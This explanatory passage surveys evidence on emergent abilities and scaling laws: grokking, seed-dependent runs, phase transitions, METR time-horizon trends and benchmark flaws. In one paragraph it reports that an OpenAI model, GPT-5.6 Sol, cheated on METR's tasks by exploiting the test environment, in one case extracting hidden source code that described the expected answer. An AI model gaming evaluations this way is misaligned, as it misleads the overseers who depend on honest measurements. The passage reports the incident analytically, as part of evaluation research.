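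| Relative model size | Step at which it learns the task | Score after 30,000 steps | Score after 60,000 steps | Score after 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 50,000 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 25,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 8 | 12,500 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

All four models learn abruptly, but if researchers train each one for 200,000 steps, they will see no jump in score across sizes. If they stop at 30,000 steps, the score jumps between sizes 2 and 4. If they stop at 60,000, it jumps between sizes 1 and 2. The position of the jump depends on when training stopped, so it doesn't mark the smallest model that can learn the task.

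Averaging over many separately learned skills can hide jumps in performance, both across model sizes and during training. Performance can also jump across sizes without jumping during training. For example, a network may be too small to represent any solution, while a slightly larger one can represent a solution and learns it gradually.

Graphs of score against training compute make these cases hard to separate, because compute depends on both model size and the length of training.

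### Sparse parity

The clearest demonstrations of hidden progress date from 2022 and 2023 and use small networks on artificial tasks. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) uses sparse parity, the same kind of task as the subtasks in Michaud and colleagues' artificial data. The network receives n random bits and must determine whether the number of ones in k particular positions is odd or even, without being told which positions matter. With 50 bits and 3 relevant positions, there are 19,600 possible sets of positions. Finding two of the three doesn't help predict the answer, because the third bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

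In most of the networks, the error stayed near 50 percent for a long time and then fell rapidly to zero. Barak and colleagues give several reasons to think that training was not a random search for the right positions, although the error alone could also fit that explanation. A random search sometimes succeeds almost at once, but none of a million runs did. The time to success depended mainly on the starting weights and much less on which examples the network saw. In a random search, a wider network would also search more sets of positions at once and finish proportionally sooner, but on a task with 40 bits and 3 relevant positions, the training time stopped falling once the network was wide enough.

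Their explanation is that each training step changes the weights for the relevant bits slightly differently from the other weights. For one simple set of starting weights, the gap is of order n^(−(k−1)/2), where n is the number of bits and k is the number of relevant ones. With 50 bits and 3 relevant positions, that is about 1/50, ignoring constants, and detecting it takes roughly 50², or 2,500, examples. These small differences add up during training long before the network's answers improve. One hidden measure, the largest change in any weight since training began, grew steadily while the error stayed flat. Its growth looked different when the researchers trained on pure noise.

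They also proved that the error plateaus in an idealised network that multiplies k weighted sums, each covering its own block of m bits. When k is at least 3 and training proceeds in infinitely small steps, the error stays at 49 percent or more for all but a small fraction of the training time. That fraction is at most proportional to m^(1−k/2). With k = 4, doubling m halves this bound.

The plateau depends on the network as well as the task. In some two-layer networks with a polynomial activation function, the error fell from the start.

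### Modular addition

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder when the sum is divided by 113. For 60 and 70, the answer is 17. They trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training pair right but did badly on the test pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, test accuracy rose sharply to nearly 100 percent. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

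The researchers worked out how the trained network adds. It represents each number a as an angle of 2πka/113 on a circle, where k is a whole number called the frequency. Adding the angles for a and b gives the angle for their sum. Numbers that have the same remainder when divided by 113 share a position on the circle, so the network doesn't need a separate step to find the remainder. It then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the difference between its angle and the angle for a + b. With only one frequency, the right answer scores 1 and the closest wrong answers score 0.998. The network combines five frequencies, which separates the right answer from the others much more clearly.

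Nanda and colleagues used the five frequencies to define two hidden measures. Restricted loss is the loss when only those frequencies remain in the network's output. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when the researchers remove only those frequencies.

| Passes through the training data | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | What the network is doing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
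| 0 to 1,400 | Stays high | Stays high | Falls | Memorising the training pairs |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Stays high | Starts to fall | Rises | Building the circle mechanism |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off | Discarding what it memorised |

Weight decay is a training rule that keeps shrinking the weights. It drives the last stage because the circle mechanism works with smaller weights than memorisation does. The networks did not grok without weight decay or a similar constraint.

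The abrupt rise in test accuracy therefore followed a long, gradual change inside the network. The rise was still real for anyone using the network, whose answers on new pairs went from mostly wrong to nearly all right. The researchers could not have used the hidden measures to forecast the rise, because they identified the five frequencies to track by studying the finished network. They acknowledge that they have no general way to predict when such a change will happen.

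### What removing the mechanism adds

A hidden measure can change before the score improves without causing the improvement. In the modular addition network, for example, the total size of the weights also changed before test accuracy rose. Researchers can test for a cause by removing the supposed mechanism from the trained network, a method called ablation.

When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies, performance fell to chance. When they kept only those five in the output, the loss fell by 70 percent. The comparison matters because removing almost any large part of a network can hurt its performance. In another test, they removed the ten directions in the network's internal activity that carry the five frequencies. The loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

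They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons in one layer with simple trigonometric formulas that described what they thought those neurons compute. Accuracy did not change and the loss rose by only 3 percent, so the formulas captured nearly everything those neurons contributed to the task.

A mechanism found in one network may be absent from another. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes later work in which different training settings produced different mechanisms for the same task. Simple one-layer networks without attention used every available frequency, while one-layer transformers used far fewer. A hidden measure designed for one network could therefore miss progress in another.

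In a monograph, Zhilin Zhao asks for four kinds of evidence that a new mechanism has produced an ability: a simple internal feature that predicts the ability, an ablation that removes it, an intervention that restores it, and a mathematical model that predicts the threshold. Nanda and colleagues supply the feature and the ablation but have no model that predicts the timing. Barak and colleagues have a mathematical model, but their evidence that hidden progress causes success comes mainly from theory and the timing of learning, not from ablation.

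### When runs fall into two groups

Most published graphs of emergent abilities show one training run at each model size. Each run starts from random weights. Havlík cites an experiment by Summers and Dinneen in which changing one starting weight by about 10^−10 had as much effect as choosing all the weights again at random. Often the final scores from different runs only scatter around a single average, but on some tasks they form two separate groups.

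Suppose that every run scores either 10 or 90, and that larger models are more likely to succeed:

| Model | Share of runs that succeed | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 20% | 26 | 10 |
| Second | 40% | 42 | 10 |
| Third | 60% | 58 | 90 |
| Largest | 80% | 74 | 90 |

The chance of success and the mean rise steadily, while the median jumps from 10 to 90. Researchers who train one model of each size have a 54 percent chance of seeing a single clean jump from 10 to 90, but the jump could fall between any two neighbouring sizes. They have a 39 percent chance of seeing at least one model do worse than the next smaller one.

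Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds for each model size. At many sizes, one group of runs failed and another did well. As models grew, the most common score jumped, but the mean and the share of runs with at least 20 percent accuracy rose gradually, except from two layers to three.

Exact-match scoring had not created this division, because the groups remained when answers were scored on a continuous measure. That measure was the highest loss on any token in an answer, averaged over the test.

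The results also support a different kind of threshold. Every run failed below a certain depth or width, but some did well above it. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the minimum capacity that the task requires. The jump in the most common score came at a larger size, so relying on it would have understated what small models could learn. But the model sizes they tested were too far apart to show how abrupt the threshold was. Good runs appeared when the number of layers rose from two to three or when the width doubled, and the change could have been gradual between the two widths.

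In a second task, models had to count from one number to another over longer ranges than they had seen in training. As width increased, mean accuracy fell and then rose, but the mean among successful runs improved throughout, so the dip came from a lower chance of success. Some of the U-shaped curves in larger models could have the same cause, but checking would require repeated runs.

Zhao and colleagues then tested the 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameter versions of Qwen2.5, a family of openly available language models. Because training these many times from scratch would have cost too much, they replaced the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer with random ones, then continued training on news text mixed with questions from MMLU. In the main experiments, they did this 80 times for each mixture.

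With 5 percent MMLU data, most of the smaller models scored near zero because they didn't answer with a valid option. With 10 percent, some still scored near zero, while others scored at or above about 25 percent, the level of random guessing. Above 20 percent, every run scored around 25 percent or higher. The larger model's runs split into two groups at lower shares of MMLU data, and with 10 percent they all scored around 25 percent or higher.

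The two groups in the smaller model also appeared in the loss on the right answer. The researchers used Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a set of results departs from the closest distribution with a single peak. If the results came from a single-peaked distribution, a departure this large would occur less than once in a thousand experiments. The training loss had only one peak, so ordinary variation between runs doesn't explain the groups.

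This is good evidence that language models can split into successes and failures depending on the seed, but the ability tested was mostly answering in the right format. All the runs shared the same pre-trained weights in the remaining layers, so the experiment doesn't show how much fully independent training runs would differ. It also doesn't establish that the jumps in GPT-3 or PaLM were due to chance.

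### What physics requires of a phase transition

The term "phase transition" has a precise meaning in physics, and *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* sets out the standard vocabulary. An experimenter varies a control parameter, such as temperature, and observes an order parameter, which describes the state of the whole system. Boiling is a first-order transition because the water's density drops abruptly. In a second-order transition, the order parameter changes continuously from zero, as an iron magnet's magnetisation does when the magnet cools through its critical temperature.

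A steep curve alone does not show that a jump is real, because even a true phase transition is slightly smooth in a finite system. As the system grows, the change must happen over a narrower range of the control parameter, becoming perfectly sharp only in the limit of infinite size.

Zhao applies this idea to a score A that depends on model scale s and on a condition λ, such as the variety of tasks in the training data. Near a critical value λ_c, the leading part of the formula is

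A = F((λ − λ_c) × s^(1/ν))

Here F is a fixed curve and ν sets how quickly the transition narrows. If F is the S-shaped curve 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and ν is 2, the range of λ over which A rises from 10 to 90 percent is 4.4/√s, or 0.44 when s is 100 and 0.044 when s is 10,000. Plotting A against (λ − λ_c) × √s would put the results for every scale on one curve.

Even a steep graph of score against model size can't show that a jump is real, because size is the control parameter and the graph can't show whether the change sharpens as the system grows. To test that, researchers would have to vary a second quantity at each model size, such as the share of arithmetic in the training data, and check whether the rise in score becomes narrower in larger models.

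Some mathematical models meet the requirement. In one that Zhao describes, the pieces of knowledge a task needs are points in a network, and links join pieces that the AI system can combine. The ability appears when enough of the points form one large connected cluster. In a very large network with random links, the largest cluster contains almost none of the points when they average fewer than one link each, about 58 percent when they average 1.5, and about 80 percent when they average 2. The share of points in the largest cluster is the order parameter, and its rise from zero becomes sharper as the network grows. To apply this to a language model, someone would have to identify the pieces of knowledge and the links.

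Another solvable model uses linear attention, a simplified version of the mechanism transformers use to combine information from different tokens. The network must learn to solve regression problems from examples in its prompt. It memorises the training problems if there are too few different ones, but with enough variety it learns a method that works on new problems. The analysis applies in the limit where the input dimension, prompt length and number of different problems all grow in proportion. The open problems Zhao lists include whether similar laws hold for nonlinear attention models.

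The theorem by Barak and colleagues also describes a change that sharpens with size. As the blocks of input bits grow, the network spends a larger fraction of its training on the plateau. But the control parameter is training time and the system size is the length of the input, so the theorem doesn't imply a jump across models of different sizes.

None of the results for trained language models described so far meets both requirements. "Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models" reports abrupt changes in several measures during training, but that doesn't show that the transition sharpens with model size. Zhao and colleagues' two groups of runs resemble the coexistence of water and steam near a first-order transition, but in the addition task some runs still failed at the largest widths and depths tested, and nobody has shown that the range in which both groups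 occur narrows in larger systems.

*Phase transition on a context-sensitive random language model with short range interactions* (2026) reports a phase transition in a collection of random grammars, even without long-range interactions. These grammars can produce strings of symbols, but they are not neural networks trained on text, so the paper doesn't fill the gap.

### A test for abrupt change

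Three-digit addition would suit a direct test. Researchers could mix a fixed share of sums into ordinary training text, leaving out the sums they plan to test. They could use a pilot study to find a share at which the ability appears between 10 million and 1 billion parameters.

At six model sizes for every tenfold increase, covering a hundredfold range would take 13 sizes, each about 1.5 times as large as the last. With 50 seeds per size and 20 training tokens per parameter, the 650 runs would take about 1.1 × 10²² operations, roughly half the training compute of the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3.

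Testing only a few seeds can miss rare successes. If 10 percent of runs succeed at a given size, the chance that every run fails is 59 percent with five runs but only about 0.5 percent with 50. Even with 50 seeds, the estimated share of successful runs has a standard error of about 7 percentage points when the true share is half.

Before training, the researchers would choose exact match and at least two continuous metrics, such as the loss on the whole answer and the highest loss on any of its tokens. They would also set aside at least 3,000 test sums, so that a model with a true accuracy of 0.1 percent would rarely score zero.

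They would then compare three descriptions of the results:

- All runs of the same size have similar scores, and those scores rise smoothly with size.
- Runs fall into two groups, and the share of successful runs rises smoothly with size.
- Nearly all runs fail below a certain size and nearly all succeed above it.

The researchers would write each description as a formula for the full distribution of scores across random seeds, because the mean alone can't distinguish the descriptions. When the mean is 50 percent, all runs may score about 50, or half may score near 0 and half near 100. The researchers would then fit the formulas to every second model size and test their predictions on the rest.

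If the third description were the best supported, the result would show that almost the whole rise occurs between two neighbouring model sizes, which differ by a factor of about 1.5. It would not prove a true discontinuity. Adding models between those sizes could narrow the range further.

Beyond the basic test, training some of the models for twice as long would show whether the jump moves to smaller sizes, as it would if some models had stopped training too early. Varying the share of sums at each size would show whether the rise narrows as models grow, which a phase transition requires. If a jump remains, ablation in successful and failed runs could test whether a particular mechanism accounts for the difference between them.

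Existing studies have some of these features but not all of them:

| Study | Model sizes | Runs per size | Main features it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 arithmetic, rescored by Schaeffer and colleagues | 4 | 1 | Closely spaced sizes and repeated runs |
| Barak and colleagues, sparse parity | Several widths | 25 in the main experiments | A natural-language task and ablation as the main evidence |
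| Nanda and colleagues, modular addition | 1 in the main experiment | 5 | A comparison across closely spaced sizes |
| Zhao and colleagues, addition | 7 widths and 8 depths | 200 | A natural-language task and ablation of the mechanism |
| Zhao and colleagues, Qwen2.5 | 2 | 80, or 20 in some experiments | Closely spaced sizes, independent pre-training and ablation |

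## What do trends across released models show?

Nobody outside the large AI companies can train hundreds of versions of a leading model to see how its abilities depend on scale, but outsiders can test each new model and plot its score against its release date. Such a graph shows how fast the best available systems are improving, but it is not a scaling law.

### Why a release date is not a scale

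The runs in a scaling ladder share a recipe and differ only in size, data or compute. Between one commercial model and the next, the developer may change all three, along with the architecture, data mixture and training method. Newer models also often have better tools and use more test-time compute (the computation used to work out an answer). The slope of a line through their scores reflects all these changes, so it can't show what ten times the training compute would do by itself.

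Crediting all of the progress in OpenAI's models to scale would be misleading. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated that the first version of GPT-4 completed half of the software tasks that take a skilled person 3.5 minutes. For GPT-5, released in 2025, the estimate was 214 minutes, or 61 times as long. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss of the company's models after pre-training in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads his graph as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and credits most of the progress between them to later training and the shift to reasoning models.

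Pachocki gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began producing major results in mathematics. If the losses use natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37 percent to 40 and then 47 percent. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the test text as a fixed, held-out snapshot of company code. The post gives no model sizes or training compute, so nobody can fit a scaling law to these losses.

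Even the flat stretch after GPT-4 is uncertain. thezvi notes a concern that the figures may not account for OpenAI's change of tokenizer with GPT-4o. An uncorrected change could hide real progress. Suppose GPT-4 has a loss of 0.91 per token on a text of 1,000 tokens, for a total of 910. A later model with the same total, but a tokenizer that splits the text into 900 tokens, would have a loss of 1.01 per token and would look worse.

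Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be. No particular failure would therefore count against his forecast, a fault that Rushing and Gomez-Lavin also found in the strong scaling hypothesis.

Companies also decide which models outsiders see. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI abandoned the planned rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, so a graph of releases would omit it. Evaluators narrow the sample further because they don't measure every model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says it is not a complete record of the most capable models, and lists GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among those without a measurement.

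### Observational scaling laws

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto studied scaling using about 100 public models instead of training new ones. Model families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into ability, so each family has its own curve when task scores are plotted against compute. The method tries to combine these curves into one.

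It starts by reducing each model's scores on standard benchmarks to a few numbers, using principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of scores that vary most between models. With a single such number, S, the assumptions are

S = u + v × log C

task score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w × S + b)))

Here C is training compute. Each family has its own u and v, while w and b are the same for all families.

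In an invented example, one family has an S of 1 at 10²² operations and 2 at 10²³. With w = 3 and b = −6, those models score 5 and 50 percent on the task. A more efficient family reaches an S of 2 with a third of the compute, so its model also scores 50 percent. A model from the first family with that much compute would score 19 percent. Both families fall on the same curve when scores are plotted against S, although their curves against compute differ.

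Ruan and colleagues fitted curves to the results of weaker models and tested them on stronger ones. Several supposedly emergent abilities followed smooth S-shaped curves, and scores on simpler benchmarks predicted how well models such as GPT-4 would do on tasks that require a series of actions.

The separate constants allow for lasting differences between families, such as better training data, without anyone having to measure them, but they can't show which difference was responsible. The effects of size and data are also hard to separate, because the two often grow together within a family. If a developer trained on the benchmark questions, S would be too high for its models, and they would fall below the curve on a fresh task. A new training method could also change the relation between S and the task, and this change couldn't be predicted from the older models.

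### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known trend over release dates is in METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long skilled people take. The current suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with answers that a program can check. METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of their successful attempts. For the others, it uses estimates or times from quality checks.

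Each model attempts each task several times. METR (2026) describes the curve it then fits, which is equivalent to

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With h at 12 hours and β at 0.6, which are close to the fitted values for Claude Opus 4.6, the predicted success rate is 91 percent on 15-minute tasks, 80 percent on 71-minute tasks, 50 percent on 12-hour tasks and 40 percent on 24-hour tasks. Because the curve is so shallow, a small change in success rates moves the horizon by hours.

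A horizon of 12 hours doesn't mean the model can work alone for 12 hours or do half of all tasks that take people that long. METR likens the human times to those of a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project, because experienced staff would often be faster.

### How fast the horizon doubles

METR fits an exponential curve to the horizons of record-setting models, and the doubling time depends on the first year it includes:

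| Models released since | Doubling time, earlier suite (170 tasks) | Doubling time, current suite (228 tasks) | Growth per year, current suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 195.8 days | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165.3 days | 130.8 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days | 17-fold |

Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of 320 minutes. Two years of growth at the slowest rate on the current suite would bring that to about 70 hours, or less than two working weeks. At the fastest rate, it would be about 1,600 hours, or 40 working weeks.

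The estimated trend depends on the tasks as well as the starting year. When METR replaced its earlier task suite, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, although the two fits used mostly the same models. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 percent. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

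Equal multiples of human time may not be equal steps in difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4o, released in 2024, had a horizon of about 5 minutes on the current suite, so the trend since 2024 begins in the range where gains are easy, and part of its speed may come from measuring difficulty in human time.

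Later data have changed the longer trends only slightly. METR's results up to April 2026, as copied by the writer Dror Poleg, show time horizons doubling about every 188 days overall and every 129 days since 2023. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found horizons doubling every two to six months in science questions and mathematics contests, so the growth is not limited to this suite.

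We can infer little about when growth might slow from the good fit of an exponential. METR found that an exponential fitted models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR rejects an S-shaped curve because the data show no slowdown, but also notes that the early part of such a curve looks exponential and can't be used to determine where the curve levels off.

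### How much one measurement can move

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting program, which had penalised steep curves and so made every curve slightly too shallow. For the strongest models, a shallower curve crosses the 50 percent line at a longer task, so the correction cut recent horizon estimates by up to 20 percent. A 20 percent cut equals about a month of progress at a doubling time of 89 days.

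The shape of the curve can also make a model's estimated horizon fall when its results improve. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes, the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The failures on easy tasks had made the curve shallower, and without them a steeper curve fitted best. For models near the limit of the suite, success on tasks that take minutes can therefore affect the estimate almost as much as success on tasks that take hours.

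Other reasonable choices also lower the estimate:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50 percent horizon |
|---|---|
| Fit another plausible curve | Up to 35 percent lower for recent models |
| Use only unpublished tasks | Falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes for Opus 4.6 |
| Adjust for errors in the human times | 25 to 40 percent lower for Opus 4.6, very uncertain |
| Count no task as longer than 8 hours | 10 to 15 percent lower for recent models |

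METR considers the selection of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any of these. Only 31 tasks take people 8 hours or more, and METR has measured human times for just 5 of them. It calls horizons above 16 hours unreliable with this suite. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that the tasks are contrived and that the sample of people is small and biased. In a note published by METR (2026), one of the measure's main authors also says that many people overstate its precision.

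Errors in the human completion times affect growth rates less than they affect the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The doubling time stays the same if an error multiplies all horizons by the same factor, but it would change if the error grew with task length. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, which could cause such an error.

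Cheating caused much larger differences for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR (2026) tested in June. The model exploited flaws in the test environment, in one case to extract hidden source code that described the expected answer. Counting such attempts as failures, as METR normally does, gave a horizon of 11.3 hours (95 percent interval 5 to 40). Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data. Counting them as successes gave over 270 hours.

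The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is 4.6 doublings, or more than a year of growth at the fastest rate. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It based its judgment that the model was not far ahead of others partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, so using this result as further evidence for the trend would be circular.

### One model, two scores

Test conditions can also change a score without any cheating. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that measures how efficiently a system learns new skills. A model connects to the puzzles through software called a harness. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 62.7 percent with the benchmark's Standard harness and 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter harness. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published both results on the same day.

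Live Science reports that rival developers had no access to the Provider Adapter. A graph comparing Astra's 99.9 percent with older models' scores on the Standard harness would therefore present a change of software as progress by the model. Astra's lower score is the fair one for comparing models, while the higher one shows what Astra could do with software that suited it.

Smaller changes in testing can also raise one model's estimate and lower another's. When METR moved the same tasks from one testing system to another, Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimated horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. METR found that the move explained only a small part of the changes between its two suites, and some of these differences are due to chance.

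### Contamination and faulty items

A model that has seen a benchmark's questions or answers in training can score well without having the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. This problem, called contamination, can create an upward trend in scores by itself, because questions and solutions spread across the web as a benchmark ages.

METR doubts that contamination explains the 40 percent drop in Opus 4.6's horizon on unpublished tasks. Almost all of the difference came from a few public machine-learning tasks that involve optimisation, and Opus 4.6 was good at such tasks elsewhere. Simple checks found no sign that it had memorised the public tasks, and Anthropic said it had not trained the model on them.

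Developers can also train for a test without seeing its items. *how to game the metr plot* points out that METR's data had only 14 tasks in the one-to-four-hour range, where the time horizons of the leading 2025 models fell, and that the tasks' topics were public. Extra training on those topics could raise a model's time horizon, even if the developer didn't intend it to.

Faulty items usually distort a trend in the other direction. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real software problems, and automated tests check whether a model's solution works. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed, and according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), at least 59.4 percent had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the benchmark. If those tests rejected every correct solution, a perfect programmer would score at most 84 percent, and progress would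 seem to stop there.

The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. A model that remembers the expected solution can pass a faulty test that rejects other correct solutions, so contamination can raise scores above the limit that such tests would otherwise impose. Epoch AI now rates the benchmark as flawed.

### From test tasks to research work

Even a sound benchmark may overstate what models can do at work. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates how often OpenAI's agents complete the company's research tasks unaided. From March to October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours.

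Applying METR's formula to these figures, with task lengths of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours representing the two ranges, gives a horizon of roughly 50 minutes in March and just over two hours in October. Both are well below the 11.3 hours METR measured for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the implied doubling time of about five months is fairly close to METR's trends. The calculation is rough because each curve is based on two points. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI also warns that staff may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the models improved.

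In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that extrapolations from benchmarks greatly overestimate real research ability. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at an 80 percent success rate grew much more slowly from June to October than those extrapolations predict. This is a good argument against applying METR's number directly to research work, but a few months of data on a changing mix of tasks can't establish a long-term rate.

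METR has begun to add less tidy tasks, including longer and more open-ended ones, in its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. Models also designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of these evaluations useful.

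### When a trend has changed

Suppose an index has risen by 15 points a year and a new model scores 5 points above the line. The result could be noise, a one-off jump or a sign of faster growth. A jump leaves later models the same distance above the old line, while faster growth takes them further and further from it:

| Months after the change | Points above the old trend after a 5-point jump | Points above the old trend if growth doubles |
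|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 5 | 10 |
| 12 | 5 | 15 |

Analysts can't distinguish the two explanations using a model released after four months. If scores typically scatter by 3 points around the line, one model after eight months is modest evidence, while several models after a year would be enough to show which explanation is right. Analysts should also choose the date of the change before looking at the scores, because choosing it afterward makes it easier to mistake noise for a break.

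*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that recent results on the institute's cyber tasks were above trend. The institute concluded that it was too early to tell whether the trend itself had changed. That was the right conclusion, because there were so few models after the possible break.

METR made a stronger claim about Anthropic in November 2026. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company and concluded that its progress on well-specified tests was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, gives the baseline as March 2024 to October 2025 and the interval for the speed-up as about 1.3 to 3 times.

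The public models alone are compatible with a single jump at Claude Mythos followed by growth at the old rate. Anthropic's unreleased models continue to move further from the old trend line, which is evidence against that explanation. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also matched the data well. That fit has an extra parameter, so it should be tested against later models.

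Other measurements show a smaller change. OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of an index that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Epoch estimates that leading models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024. The 17 percent gap is weak evidence of acceleration because the periods and versions of the index differ.

Even a lasting change of slope would not show what caused it. METR attributes most of Anthropic's speed-up to help from AI models, but more compute, more staff or better training methods could produce the same change. Separating these causes requires data on how the research was done, and Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from METR's report.

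## What must a study report to support its claim?

Commercial secrecy explains some gaps in the evidence on scaling, but researchers also leave out details that would cost almost nothing to publish. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 papers on scaling in language, vision, speech and other fields. They counted how many supplied what another researcher would need to repeat the analysis:

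| What the paper supplied | Papers out of 51 |
|---|---|
| A fitted scaling law | 45 |
| A description of the training setup | 40 |
| Definitions of the variables in the formula | 36 |
| A description of how the researchers evaluated the models | 29 |
| A description of the curve fitting | 28 |
| Analysis code | 19 |
| Scores or model checkpoints | 17 |

Of the 51 papers, 45 fitted a scaling law, and at least 17 of those 45 (38 percent) did not describe how they fitted it. Among the papers that gave the number of data points behind each law, most had fewer than 50 and some had only four. More than half of the 51 papers did not report any meaningful check that the law was correct.

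### What the checklist would expose

Li and colleagues propose a four-part reporting checklist covering the formula, the training setup, the data collection and the fitting. To test how much these choices matter, they varied them and refitted scaling laws to the 245 runs recovered from the Chinchilla paper, the runs of Porian and colleagues, and new models with 12 million to 1 billion parameters. They often describe a fit by how close it comes to the published Chinchilla law, which did not match the data it was derived from, so their experiments show how much a choice can change the result but not which choice is right.

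Under the first part, researchers state the formula, its variables and its assumptions. Readers could then see whether the formula omits the irreducible loss, an omission that reduced the exponent from 0.34 to 0.062 in the earlier worked example. They could also see whether the formula assumes the study's conclusion. Some studies simplify the Chinchilla formula by giving model size and data the same exponent. The best model size then always grows with compute as C^0.5, so a reader who didn't know about the simplification could mistake 0.5 for a finding. When Li and colleagues tried the formula that Kaplan and colleagues used in 2020, it kept giving an optimal dataset of one data point. They attribute this partly to how little the 2020 paper reported about its procedure.

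The training setup includes the number and sizes of the models, the amount of data, the method of counting parameters and compute, and the choice of settings such as the learning rate. Reporting these details in full would have exposed most of the differences between the 2020 study and Chinchilla, including the uncounted parameters and the long warm-up. It would also reveal when the range of runs is too narrow. Li and colleagues found that the best ratio for large budgets came out below 18 tokens per parameter when they fitted only runs with at most 18, and above 22 when they fitted only runs with at least 22.

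A study should state how it calculated compute, even if it used a standard approximation. Replacing an exact count of compute with 6 × N × D made no visible difference to the language models that Li and colleagues fitted. But *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for comparing methods of scaling analysis, reports that the same approximation made the Chinchilla formula fail to predict the best size for models that match images with text, using a separate network for each.

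Li and colleagues' advice to fix the learning rate across runs, or change it by a set formula, deserves caution because a stable fit can still be wrong. They found that choosing the best rate for each run gave less stable fits than using one rate throughout. But a rate that suits large models and not small ones can tilt the whole curve, as the long warm-up did in the 2020 study.

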